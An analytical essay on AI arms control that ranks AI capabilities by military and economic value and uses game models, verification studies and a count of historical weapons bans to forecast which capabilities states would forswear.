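# Ranking AI capabilities by military and economic value to predict which ones states would forswear

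## What it means for a state to give up an AI capability

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, produce, hold or use. Governments have discussed such limits for artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade, with uneven results. In November 2026, for example, Russia and the United States kept a UN conference in Geneva from opening treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). On Friday of the same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

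States give up weapons more readily when they have little use for them. AI may follow the same pattern, since armed forces expect a lot from autonomous weapons, while few leaders want a machine that could start a major war without them. If so, one could rank AI capabilities by their value to states and expect bans on the least valuable. Testing that forecast requires being clear about what "given up" means, because people use the phrase both when a state scraps an arsenal and when it promises not to do something it never planned to do.

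### Forswearing and lesser kinds of restraint

A state forswears a capability when it promises not to build it, or not to use it, at all. Most arms control measures require less. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a survey of attempts at restraint from ancient prohibitions on poison onward, orders the measures by the stage in a weapon's life at which they apply. Non-proliferation measures apply earliest and try to keep the underlying technology from spreading, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Bans, such as the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions, leave the technology open to everyone but prohibit developing, producing or stockpiling the weapon. Arms-limitation treaties permit the weapon but cap the number. Rules on use in war apply last, and either restrict the weapon to certain circumstances or prohibit its use entirely.

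Forswearing covers the bans and the complete prohibitions on use. A state that accepts a cap gives up only what exceeds it, and one that accepts conditions on use keeps the weapon and may hope to keep most of its military value. As Lamberth and Scharre recount in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the same study, maritime law at the time of the First World War required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. This was a heavy restriction, but it did not require any navy to give up its submarines. Non-proliferation is a mixed case. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty forswears them by promising never to acquire them, but the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognizes make no such promise.

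To forswear a capability, a state must promise to give it up, but the promise need not be a treaty. Scharre and Lamberth found that an agreement's legal status had little or no bearing on its success. A spoken understanding between two presidents could therefore count in principle, even if, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained it in practical terms. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying neutron bombs without any formal agreement. Their restraint was perhaps more valuable than many treaties, but neither had forsworn the weapon, because either could have changed its mind without breaking a promise.

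States also attach conditions to their promises. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare would no longer bind them if another country broke it, so they gave up only the first use of gas. A state can therefore make a promise about use while keeping a full stockpile. This will matter for AI, where promises about use are often the only kind available.

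### When giving something up costs nothing

In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, argued that states mostly keep their international agreements, even without much threat of punishment. They took this as good news for international law. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that states mostly comply but disputed that this was good news.

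A high rate of treaty compliance may mean that states would honor almost any agreement, or that they sign only the easy ones. "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" illustrates the problem with school orchestras. A school board member who wants to cut music spending attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a neighboring district that has cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But an orchestra with no time to rehearse can avoid embarrassment by playing Haydn where it would once have played Mahler, and counting wrong notes will not reveal that change. States similarly choose which treaties to sign from a very large set of possible ones, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

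To tell these apart, we need to know how hard the piece was to give up. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation, meaning the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a treaty, so they suggest using the situation on the day of signing, or the trend in the years before it, as a stand-in. Both are crude, as they admit, but good enough to show large differences. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, the SALT interim agreement of 1972, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building no more of them, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The START treaty of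 1991, by contrast, cut warheads by about 40 percent, though even that figure is hard to interpret because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway.

A state loses nothing by restraint when the depth is zero, meaning that it gives up something it would not have built or used anyway. The seabed treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union proposed to keep nuclear weapons off the ocean floor more than twelve miles from shore, probably came close to zero depth. Time's *Armaments: Hands Beneath the Sea* judged at the time that the treaty was not nearly as important as the partial test ban of 1963.

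States can be expected to agree mostly to shallow limits like these, because deeper ones are harder to enforce. Downs and colleagues model two states that would each set a tariff of 100 percent without an agreement. As the agreed reduction gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the agreement needs a heavier punishment to survive. A treaty that lowers tariffs by 5 percent survives if a cheater can expect two rounds of retaliation. The deepest treaty that even permanent retaliation can sustain lowers them by about 37 percent. These figures apply only to the tariff example, but the relation should hold wherever each side would gain by cheating while the other complies. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s fits this pattern. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement up to their own time, and also the one with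 the most violations. For example, it allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and two American ones were nearly 36,000.

Depth also differs among parties to the same agreement. About 100 countries at the Geneva conference wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, while large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). A country with no prospect of building such weapons gives up nothing by accepting a ban, which might protect it from countries that can build them. The number of states that favor a ban is therefore a poor measure of how much would change if it passed.

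A state's promise to give up something it doesn't want can still be useful. A state with no intention of putting missiles on the seabed may want a rule against it, for assurance that its rival won't put them there either. Shallow agreements can prepare the way for deeper ones, and a promise can become a sacrifice after signing if the technology improves and the state comes to want what it gave up. But such promises complicate the forecast. If states banned only the AI capabilities that none of them wanted, a ranking by value would predict the bans very well, but the bans would change almost nothing.

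### Why the ranking cannot be of "AI"

Scharre and Lamberth point out that a rule of "no AI" would lack the clarity of "no gas", which soldiers on both sides of a front can understand. Poison gas has a fairly narrow military purpose, while AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to any single weapon, and people disagree about which computer programs count as AI. The nearest historical equivalent to a ban on military AI would have been a pledge in the late nineteenth century to fight without industry, which would have left unclear whether an army could move its troops on civilian railways or merchant steamships. Many military uses of AI are similarly in the background, such as predicting when an engine will need repair or sorting through images faster than a clerk could. A state that gave up AI altogether would lose all of these uses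 along with the ones that had worried its neighbors.

The ranking has to list capabilities, meaning specific things that people can use an AI system to do, such as selecting targets. One system can have many capabilities. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage could help a rescue team after a flood, help an analyst count tanks, or guide a missile in its last seconds of flight. The software is much the same in each case, but it differs in how much it is worth to a state and how much it alarms other states.

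The industrial age provides some support for dividing a technology up in this way. Between 1868 and 1936, the European powers signed agreements on exploding and expanding bullets, poison gas, submarines and aircraft. None was meant to stop the spread of chemistry or the combustion engine. Several of the agreements failed, but according to Scharre and Lamberth, difficulty defining the weapons was not the reason.

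Prohibited AI capabilities are hard to separate from permitted ones. A permitted weapon and a prohibited one may look identical from outside and differ only in their programming. Lamberth and Scharre, writing when GPT-4 was among the leading models, observed that large general models have abilities relevant to cyber, chemical and biological attack by default, as part of being generally capable. Today's models are far stronger. It is easier for a government to decide not to build a land mine factory than to build a general model that is excellent at programming but unable to attack computer networks. A state with a strong general model may still be able to promise not to use such a capability, but it has already built it.

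### The forecast as an argument

With these terms the forecast can take a definite shape. It rests on three premises:

1. States forswear capabilities that have low value to them.
2. Observers can judge that value in advance.
3. AI capabilities are separable enough for a state to ban one and keep another.

A ranking of AI capabilities by their value to states also roughly predicts which ones states will forswear, with the lowest-ranked the likeliest, if three premises hold. The first is that states are more willing to give up capabilities they value less. The second is that a capability's value can be judged before states decide whether to keep it. Without this premise the ranking can't be a forecast, since anyone can explain afterward that a weapon nobody kept must have been of little use. The third, which is less obvious, is that a state can give up one capability without losing others.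 If giving up a nearly worthless capability also meant giving up a valuable one, the state would lose the value of both, and the first capability's low rank would be misleading.

The history of weapons bans bears most directly on the first premise. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that most successful bans concern weapons that are not especially effective, though they warn against turning this into a rule. A proper test of the premise would also cover failed bans and the many weak weapons that no one tried to ban. Low value might be nearly necessary for a ban but far from sufficient. Current negotiations also provide evidence, because they show which governments resist which restrictions. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that the countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, hung back at Geneva. Downs and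 colleagues warn that the treaties on record are the ones that states chose to sign, and this limitation applies to all such evidence.

The evidence on the second premise is the record of earlier guesses about new weapons. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 drew up rules for expanding bullets and for gas, both new at the time. Police forces now use expanding bullets routinely, partly because they are less likely to pass through a person and hit a bystander. The rule on gas covered only projectiles, and in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. Lamberth and Scharre think that governments that cannot tell what a weapon is worth may lean toward keeping the option open, and that talk of AI as a "game-changing" technology could strengthen this tendency. But a weapon is easier to give up before an army depends on it, so the best time for a ban may be when it is hardest to estimate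 what states would lose by agreeing to it.

The third premise depends partly on engineering and partly on drafting. The protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent in its favor, since it prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness but leaves armies free to use "dazzlers", which blind a person temporarily. For AI, much depends on whether a similar distinction can be maintained when the difference lies in software. Lamberth and Scharre explain that if the permitted and prohibited versions of a system differ only in their code, a state can show inspectors the permitted version and install the prohibited one after they leave, far faster than anyone could build a missile.

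## How to judge what a capability is worth to a state

The most obvious part of a capability's worth to a state is its battlefield effectiveness, or how much it helps the state win a fight. A strike drone that can still find its target after jamming has cut the link to its pilot is worth more than one that can't. Scharre and Lamberth build on two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who differ on details but agree that effectiveness is arguably the main influence on whether states will accept limits on a weapon.

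Even an effective capability is worth less to a state if something else would do the job nearly as well, so a ranking should place it lower. An army could plan its supply convoys without AI by employing more staff officers, but no number of officers could assign interceptors to three hundred incoming drones in half a minute. Crootof expects states to keep a weapon when they have no other way to achieve its purpose.

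Some capabilities also bring an economic return. AI that searches programs for security flaws lets a software company repair its products and an intelligence agency break into other people's, so a government that forswore it would lose both uses. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses Anthropic's Mythos model and argues that a lab that offers such a system only to selected partners has already conceded that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

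A state may also value the right to use a capability later, even if it has no plans to use it now. A navy that would never let a submarine pick its own targets today might want to in fifteen years, if the software improves and an enemy learns to block all radio contact. This option value is easy to overlook because the state's current forces don't reflect it.

A ranking should also count the harm a state would suffer if a rival had the same capability. AI that helps engineers find and fix flaws in their own country's power grid can also find flaws in another country's grid. Scharre and Lamberth describe arms control's appeal as a balance between a state's wish to keep a weapon and its wish to stop adversaries from using it. A ranking based only on the first wish would miss the main reason states agree to ban anything useful.

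### Which assets are strategic

Governments call the assets that matter most to them "strategic". As Ding and Dafoe complain in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), people often use the word loosely, or to advance an agenda of their own. They propose a formula instead:

Strategic level of an asset = Importance × Externality × Nationalization

Importance is the asset's military or economic usefulness. Externality is the extent to which its benefits and harms fall on people other than the firm or military organization that controls it. When externalities are large, that organization will invest too little or too much unless the government intervenes. Nationalization here means the extent to which those wider effects stay within one nation rather than spreading to others, not state ownership. Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores near zero on any of them is not strategic. Bread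 is important to every country, but ordinary markets supply it well enough. A vaccine recipe that anyone may copy is important and has large externalities, but it gives no country an edge over another.

An asset can score highly because a lead in it is self-reinforcing, which Ding and Dafoe call the cumulative logic. In advanced chipmaking, for example, entry costs so much that a country that falls behind may never catch up. Their infrastructure logic covers technologies that make much of an economy and its armed forces more productive, so that the inventor collects only a small part of the benefit. Electricity is the standard example. Their dependency logic covers goods that have few substitutes and that a foreign supplier could cut off.

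AI may fit all of these descriptions at once. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* warns that countries could use or withhold AI systems and hardware to influence other countries that rely on them. *Digital oil* (Russell and McGravey, 2025) finds that oil is a better comparison for chips and AI than nuclear technology is, partly because private companies dominate both industries and both have vulnerable supply chains.

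The formula shows which assets deserve attention from the top of a government, but not which ones it would refuse to give up. A ranking can still take into account who ends up with the benefit, as the formula does. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, reports that open-source models have consistently closed the gap to the best models within months. If that continues, nationalization is low for general AI ability, and a state that builds a new capability should expect its rival to have it soon afterward.

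### A model of when states would want a ban

Suppose two identical states each decide whether to have a capability. A state that has it gains V, which combines effectiveness, uniqueness and economic return. That state also bears an expected loss A from its own accidents and misuse, so the net value is V − A. Each state loses D if its rival has the capability. If neither has it, both get zero.

D depends only on what the rival does. Whatever the rival chooses, having the capability therefore changes a state's own result by V − A, and the state will want it if V is greater than A. If both have it, each ends up with V − A − D. Comparing that figure with zero tells us whether they would rather have a mutual ban:

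- If V is below A, each state abstains without any agreement.
- If V lies between A and A + D, each state builds the capability, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Both prefer a mutual ban, but each would gain by cheating on it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.
- If V exceeds A + D, both states are better off with the capability even though the rival has it too, and neither wants a ban.

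The table shows the arithmetic for one capability in each case. The numbers and the placement of the capabilities are invented, for illustration only.

| Capability | V | A | D | Only this state has it (V − A) | Both states have it (V − A − D) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching nuclear weapons without human approval | 2 | 9 | 6 | −7 | −13 | Both abstain anyway |
| Breaking into a rival's power grid | 6 | 2 | 7 | 4 | −3 | Both want a ban, and both are tempted to cheat |
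| Sorting satellite images | 8 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 | Neither wants a ban |

A ban on the nuclear capability would change nothing that either state does, so this is the only row where restraint requires no sacrifice. A ban on breaking into power grids would raise each state's result from −3 to 0, while a ban on sorting images would lower each state's result by 3. Agreements therefore matter most in the middle zone, where a ban can change what states do and leave both better off.

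Autonomous weapons could belong there too. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic dilemmas for testing AI models, includes one in which a defense minister negotiates with a rival over autonomous strike drones. If both countries limit the drones, they stay roughly equal. If neither does, both live with a constant risk of misfires. The minister does best if only the rival limits its drones. When asked to choose for the minister, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the drones and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. But the scenario's designers set the payoffs, and real defense ministries may value the outcomes differently.

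The model gives some support to a forecast based on value. In the middle zone, a state's temptation to cheat is V − A, and its gain from a ban that holds is D − (V − A). These add up to D, so as a capability becomes more valuable, the temptation grows and the gain shrinks by the same amount, until the state no longer wants the ban.

A forecast of which capabilities states would forswear should compare each capability's net value to its owner with D, the harm a rival could do with it. If one capability has a net value of 4 and a D of 3, and another has a net value of 6 and a D of 15, a list ordered by net value would predict a ban on the first before the second. But both states would gain 9 from banning the second, and neither would want to ban the first because each would lose 1. Both sides may therefore want to be rid of a capability that ranks near the top of a list of useful weapons.

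If a weapon is useful only against the rival, and one side's gain is the other's loss, then D equals V. V can then never exceed A + D, so two identical states should always want the weapon banned. A state that refuses a ban must have another reason, such as the capability's value for civilian work or against weaker opponents, or doubt that its rival would comply.

A state may also expect to stay ahead. States differ, and the one with the better technology has a higher V and probably a lower D. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage among the aims of arms control, along with disarmament and stability. Maurer found that during the Cold War the United States favored limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. A proposal to ban a capability may therefore be better evidence of which state is behind than of what the capability is worth.

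A is also too simple if one state's accident can harm everyone, because part of A then belongs in D. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds a related model of superintelligence around this kind of shared harm.

### What it costs to promise for good

Option value can give a state reason not to forswear a capability even where V is below A. Suppose a capability has a V of 1 and an A of 3 today, so neither state wants it. There is a one-in-four chance that better engineering will raise V to 10, while A stays at 3 and D is 4. Both states would then be better off by 3 with the capability than without it, so a permanent ban today would leave each worse off by 0.75 on average. These numbers are invented too, but they show how a government could sincerely say it has no plans for a weapon and still refuse to forswear it.

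The example depends on D being small. If D were 9 instead of 4, the improved capability would leave both states worse off, and each would have a reason to accept the ban now, before being tempted by it. Uncertainty about the future can therefore make states either more or less willing to accept a ban.

Withdrawal clauses let states recover some of this option value. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, let a member leave if it cites extraordinary events. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects states to want such clauses especially for AI, because a government's view of the risks and benefits is likely to change faster than in other fields. For a limit on the computing power used to train AI, Finke recommends four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data center has taken to construct.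 Members could then respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly caught up. Only about 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods that short.

An exit clause that lets a state leave at four months' notice lets its rival do the same. The state gives up less by making such a promise, but the promise also protects it less from D, which was its reason for wanting one.

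### How long a cheater can hide

In the middle zone, a ban holds only if cheating does not pay over the long run. Suppose that each state counts next year's results at 90 percent of this year's, and that a cheater has the capability to itself for n years before its rival finds out and builds one too. The cheater gains V − A every year from the start but suffers D only after n years, and the delay shrinks that loss to 0.9ⁿ of its size. Cheating does not pay if

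V − A ≤ 0.9ⁿ × D

For the power grid capability, V − A is 4 and D is 7, so the ban holds if each state can expect to catch the other within five years. If V rose from 6 to 8, both states would still prefer the ban, but they would have to catch a cheater within one year. Bans on more valuable capabilities require faster detection, which is another reason to expect states to ban capabilities lower on the list.

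*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to larger agreements meant to restrain an AI race. It compares them by how much the first state to break the agreement would improve its chance of winning. By that test, an agreement that leaves each state able to restart at full speed could be less stable than one that slows down a cheater.

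Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that the time a cheater needs to catch up can shrink even while everyone complies. In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both pause their most advanced AI development but keep adding computing power. A follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but fewer than 6 after two years. The leader must therefore monitor more closely as the pause goes on, and the pause survives only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperation. In Gan's example, the pause lasts just under 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost rules it out from the beginning. The figures rest on assumed payoffs and an invented scenario, but they show how a ban can fail without the capability becoming any more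 valuable.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring consumes and leaves out the danger of admitting a rival's inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider that danger the main obstacle to arms control. They ask why two states so seldom negotiate the result that an arms race would produce, when they could often do so and save the money. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain it, because a state can show that it is complying by opening its bases and factories. But inspectors who come to count one kind of missile may also learn how to destroy the base.

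Coe and Vaynman model one state that might arm and another that watches for it. They set aside as "uninteresting" the case in which the first state would not arm even without an agreement, so their analysis covers only restraint that requires a state to give something up. For an agreement to work, the state must reveal enough that the risk of detection deters secret arming, but not so much that its rival would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

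If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum on how much inspection it could accept. Some agreement would then always be possible in the model, even if a cheater could quickly gain a decisive weapon and its rival could respond only slowly. The rival would be no worse off than without the agreement, since it would see the cheating at once and could respond just as fast. A capability's high value makes an agreement harder by raising the minimum amount of inspection needed, but an agreement becomes impossible only because of what that much inspection would expose.

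The great powers between the world wars limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. A commercial aircraft factory could switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Inspectors would also have revealed shortages. The British Admiralty warned in 1932 that some British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know.

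US and Soviet negotiators found a way around a similar problem in the 1980s. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would see too much. In the second round, the United States proposed continuous inspection at only one production facility, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership came to think that its military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting secrets. Proving that the missiles were gone had become less dangerous, even though the missiles still had value.

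A verification method for AI would have to show that a system lacks a prohibited capability without revealing how the system works. Even cooperation on safety can raise concerns about disclosure. The risks of joint research listed in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) include that it could require a state to disclose sensitive information or could improve a rival's capabilities.

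States could also ban something broader that is easier to see. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could in principle have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have removed the need to tell a tractor from a future tank. But this would have deprived the whole economy of the value of motor vehicles. Similarly, limits on the computing power used to train AI are easier to check than a rule about what a model can do, but they also restrict uses that nobody objects to. States may therefore be able to ban a capability near the bottom of the ranking only by also giving up much of what ranks above it.

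### Telling military from civilian uses

The danger of inspection varies by technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains much of the difference by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, given its appearance, how it is developed and deployed, and how quickly someone could convert it. When it is low, monitors must look more closely. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When it is high, inspectors who look closely will also see many other things.

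Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, some of which changed enough over time to count more than once, for 29 cases in all:

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970 | Modest prospects, with limited inspections or none: 16 cases, including warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections: 6 cases, including nuclear technology | Worst prospects: 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons |

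They call the last combination a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

The same technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. US intelligence could tell them apart without inspectors, and the superpowers agreed on limits. In space, however, peaceful and military uses became harder to tell apart. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the US Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite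 weapon, and three rounds of talks on banning such weapons failed.

States may therefore be able to ban one capability but not another of equal value. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact, because only warships are large physical objects that look different from their civilian counterparts. Suppose that both have a net value of 4 and a D of 7, but that spies would notice a new warship within two years, while hostile code could sit undetected on a server for ten. Only the ban on warships would meet the five-year limit, even though both states want the two bans equally.

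Vaynman and Volpe expect AI as a whole to fall in the dead zone. Inspectors would have to read a system's code to learn its purpose, and governments will not want to reveal code that could expose their other systems. They suggest that states instead regulate behavior, which others can observe even when they can't observe a state's capabilities. However, others would then detect a violation only after it had caused harm.

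Their conclusion may be too broad for ranking individual capabilities. Their data exclude technologies that merely support weapons, and they treat AI as a single technology with many uses, although some of its capabilities have very few. Software for launching nuclear weapons has one use and no civilian market, which would place it among the niche technologies where states have sometimes accepted inspections. But nuclear command systems are among the last things a state would show to a rival, and in Coe and Vaynman's model this would count against inspections however narrow the software's purpose. A capability can therefore score low on integration and still involve a secret valuable enough to rule out inspection.

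### The danger of circular evidence

Official statements are the easiest evidence of value to find, but officials have reasons to exaggerate, as Ding and Dafoe's complaint about the word "strategic" suggests, and their policies may not match their words. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" on its cover. The administration then drew criticism from national security experts for resuming sales of certain Nvidia chips to China, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts. Anyone who read only the plan would have expected the administration to keep those chips from its main competitor.

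Budgets and deployments are better evidence because they cost money. But a defense ministry can buy one general model for a hundred tasks, and its budget won't show which of those tasks it cares about. Software is also cheap to copy, so low spending doesn't necessarily mean low value. Current deployments also don't show option value, which is the value of being able to use a capability later.

Budgets also do not show whether a state would prefer a ban. In the V, A, D model, a state builds a capability whenever V exceeds A, even if it wants a ban, because it has to arm while its rival does. Heavy spending can therefore show that a capability is not in the bottom zone, but it does not distinguish the middle zone, where the state would prefer a ban, from the top zone, where it would not. That distinction determines whether a useful agreement is possible.

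Inferring a capability's value from how states negotiate over it makes the forecast circular. If someone ranks autonomous weapons high because the United States and Russia would not ban them, that refusal cannot also be evidence that states keep valuable weapons. Any weapon that states refused to ban would be counted as valuable, so no refusal could count against the forecast.

A state that refuses to sign an agreement or admit inspectors may value the capability highly, but it may also want to keep the option of pursuing it later, distrust the other side, or fear what inspectors would see. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for years after the 1991 Gulf War, and senior US officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It resisted the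 most intrusive inspections because the United States was trying to organize Saddam Hussein's overthrow and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that concealed the weapons programs also handled Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not examine the programs without learning about his security.

A fair test ranks capabilities using only evidence from before the negotiations, such as military doctrine, test results, purchases and the availability of substitutes, and then compares the ranking with states' votes and signatures. For past weapons, the ranking has to rely on what governments knew when they decided, not on how useful the weapons later turned out to be.

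## What past weapons bans show about military value

In 1928, M. W. Royse, who studied early attempts to regulate aerial bombing, concluded that the more effective a weapon is, the less states restrict it, at least roughly. The law professor Crootof (2015), who quotes Royse, finds that later practice supports this to some degree, though with exceptions.

### Three explanations of why bans succeed

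Three studies have tried to work out why some bans last and others fail. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, finds six properties of a weapon that affect whether states will accept limits on it. Effectiveness comes first. It includes access, or whether a weapon can reach enemies that other weapons can't, and dominance, or whether it can decide a battle or a war. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons can reach soldiers in bunkers and trenches, and armies may still lawfully use them against soldiers despite long campaigns for a ban. The other five properties are:

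- novelty, where the record is mixed
- deployment, or how widely armed forces have already adopted the weapon
- medical compatibility, or whether field hospitals can treat the wounds it causes
- disruptiveness, or whether it threatens those who benefit from the existing way of fighting
- notoriety, or how strongly the public objects to it

People often try to ban a weapon because it is disruptive, and the ban then fails for the same reason. Medieval popes condemned the crossbow, perhaps because an untrained commoner could kill an armored knight with one, but European rulers still hurried to add crossbowmen to their armies.

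Crootof lists eight factors and pays more attention to how the ban itself works. Two are whether the weapon causes needless suffering and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. Campaigners have alleged needless suffering in nearly every modern attempt at a ban, so Crootof doubts the argument makes much difference by itself. Two more concern usefulness, namely whether the weapon is ineffective and whether armies have other means of doing the same job. The other four are clear and narrow wording, earlier rules on similar weapons, public concern, and the commitment of states, above all those that make or use the weapon.

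Scharre and Lamberth sort the factors from both lists by whether they affect the desirability or the feasibility of arms control. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, which covers cruelty, indiscriminate effects and danger to political stability. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can obey it, whether states can verify that others obey it, and how many states must agree.

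Scharre and Lamberth treat a weapon's effectiveness as the most important factor in whether a ban succeeds, and they read Watts and Crootof as doing the same. Watts says only that it "may be" the most important factor. Crootof does not weigh the factors against each other, and calls state commitment the best indicator of whether a ban will succeed. Using that indicator here would be circular, because the forecast is meant to predict whether states will commit. Crootof's more useful finding is that most failed bans were on extremely effective weapons that did something nothing else could do at the time.

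### A count of the successful bans

Scharre and Lamberth also list 44 attempts at arms control, from the ancient Hindu Laws of Manu to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, with success ratings taken from Scharre's doctoral thesis. They do not rate the weapons' military value, so anyone counting how many successful bans covered weapons of little value would have to judge that value themselves, and Scharre and Lamberth might dispute those judgments.

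In the count below, a ban is any entry that Scharre classes as banning a particular weapon's use, deployment, possession or production, rather than limiting or regulating it. The count leaves out agreements that only try to stop a weapon from spreading, ancient codes whose effects nobody knows, and the general rule against needless injury, which names no weapon. A ban counts as successful if Scharre rates it at least generally successful and it has not since collapsed. The 1868 ban on exploding bullets also counts as successful, since armies have followed its intent.

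A weapon is rated low value if Scharre and Lamberth's case histories describe it as adding little militarily, and useful if they describe a clear military purpose. Where they don't discuss its value, the rating follows Watts and Crootof. The value is rated doubtful if the studies conflict or give no clear answer.

| Military value | Successful bans | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Exploding bullets, weapons in Antarctica, weapons on the moon, weapons of mass destruction in space, nuclear weapons on the seabed, undetectable fragments, biological weapons (1972) | 7 |
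| Useful | Expanding bullets, blinding lasers, changing the environment as a weapon, land mines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons in nuclear-free zones | 6 |
| Doubtful | Poisoned bullets, poison, use of gas and germs (1925), chemical weapons (1993) | 4 |

Only 7 of the 17 successful bans clearly concerned weapons of low value, and adding the four doubtful cases would raise the count to 11. Scharre and Lamberth's conclusion that most successful bans are on weapons that aren't very effective therefore depends on how one rates gas and poison. Some bans on useful weapons, however, required little of their members. The countries in nuclear-free zones, for example, had no nuclear weapons to give up when they joined.

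Another six bans failed or collapsed. Four covered weapons that were useful or became so: crossbows, submarines, explosives dropped from the air, and intermediate-range missiles. The other two covered the bombing of undefended cities, which Scharre and Lamberth think achieved little militarily, and gas shells, which were banned in 1899 before anyone knew their value. Altogether, bans succeeded for 7 of the 8 low-value weapons and 6 of the 10 useful ones. The difference is in the predicted direction, but there are so few cases that reclassifying two or three weapons would change it a good deal.

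### Weapons with a substitute

The 1980 ban on undetectable fragments is the clearest case of states giving up nothing of military value. A bullet that leaves glass in the body disables a soldier no better than an ordinary one, but the wound is harder to treat because surgeons can't find the glass on an x-ray. Armies have never fielded such bullets, and 120 states had ratified the ban by July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

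Blinding lasers are a harder case, because a weapon that blinds enemy soldiers would be useful and many armed forces could build one. Watts cites reports that the US Army had at least ten laser weapons in development when negotiators met in 1995, although most seem to have been for disabling optical sensors. Yet the states at the conference agreed to ban blinding lasers, and 110 states had ratified the ban by July 2024.

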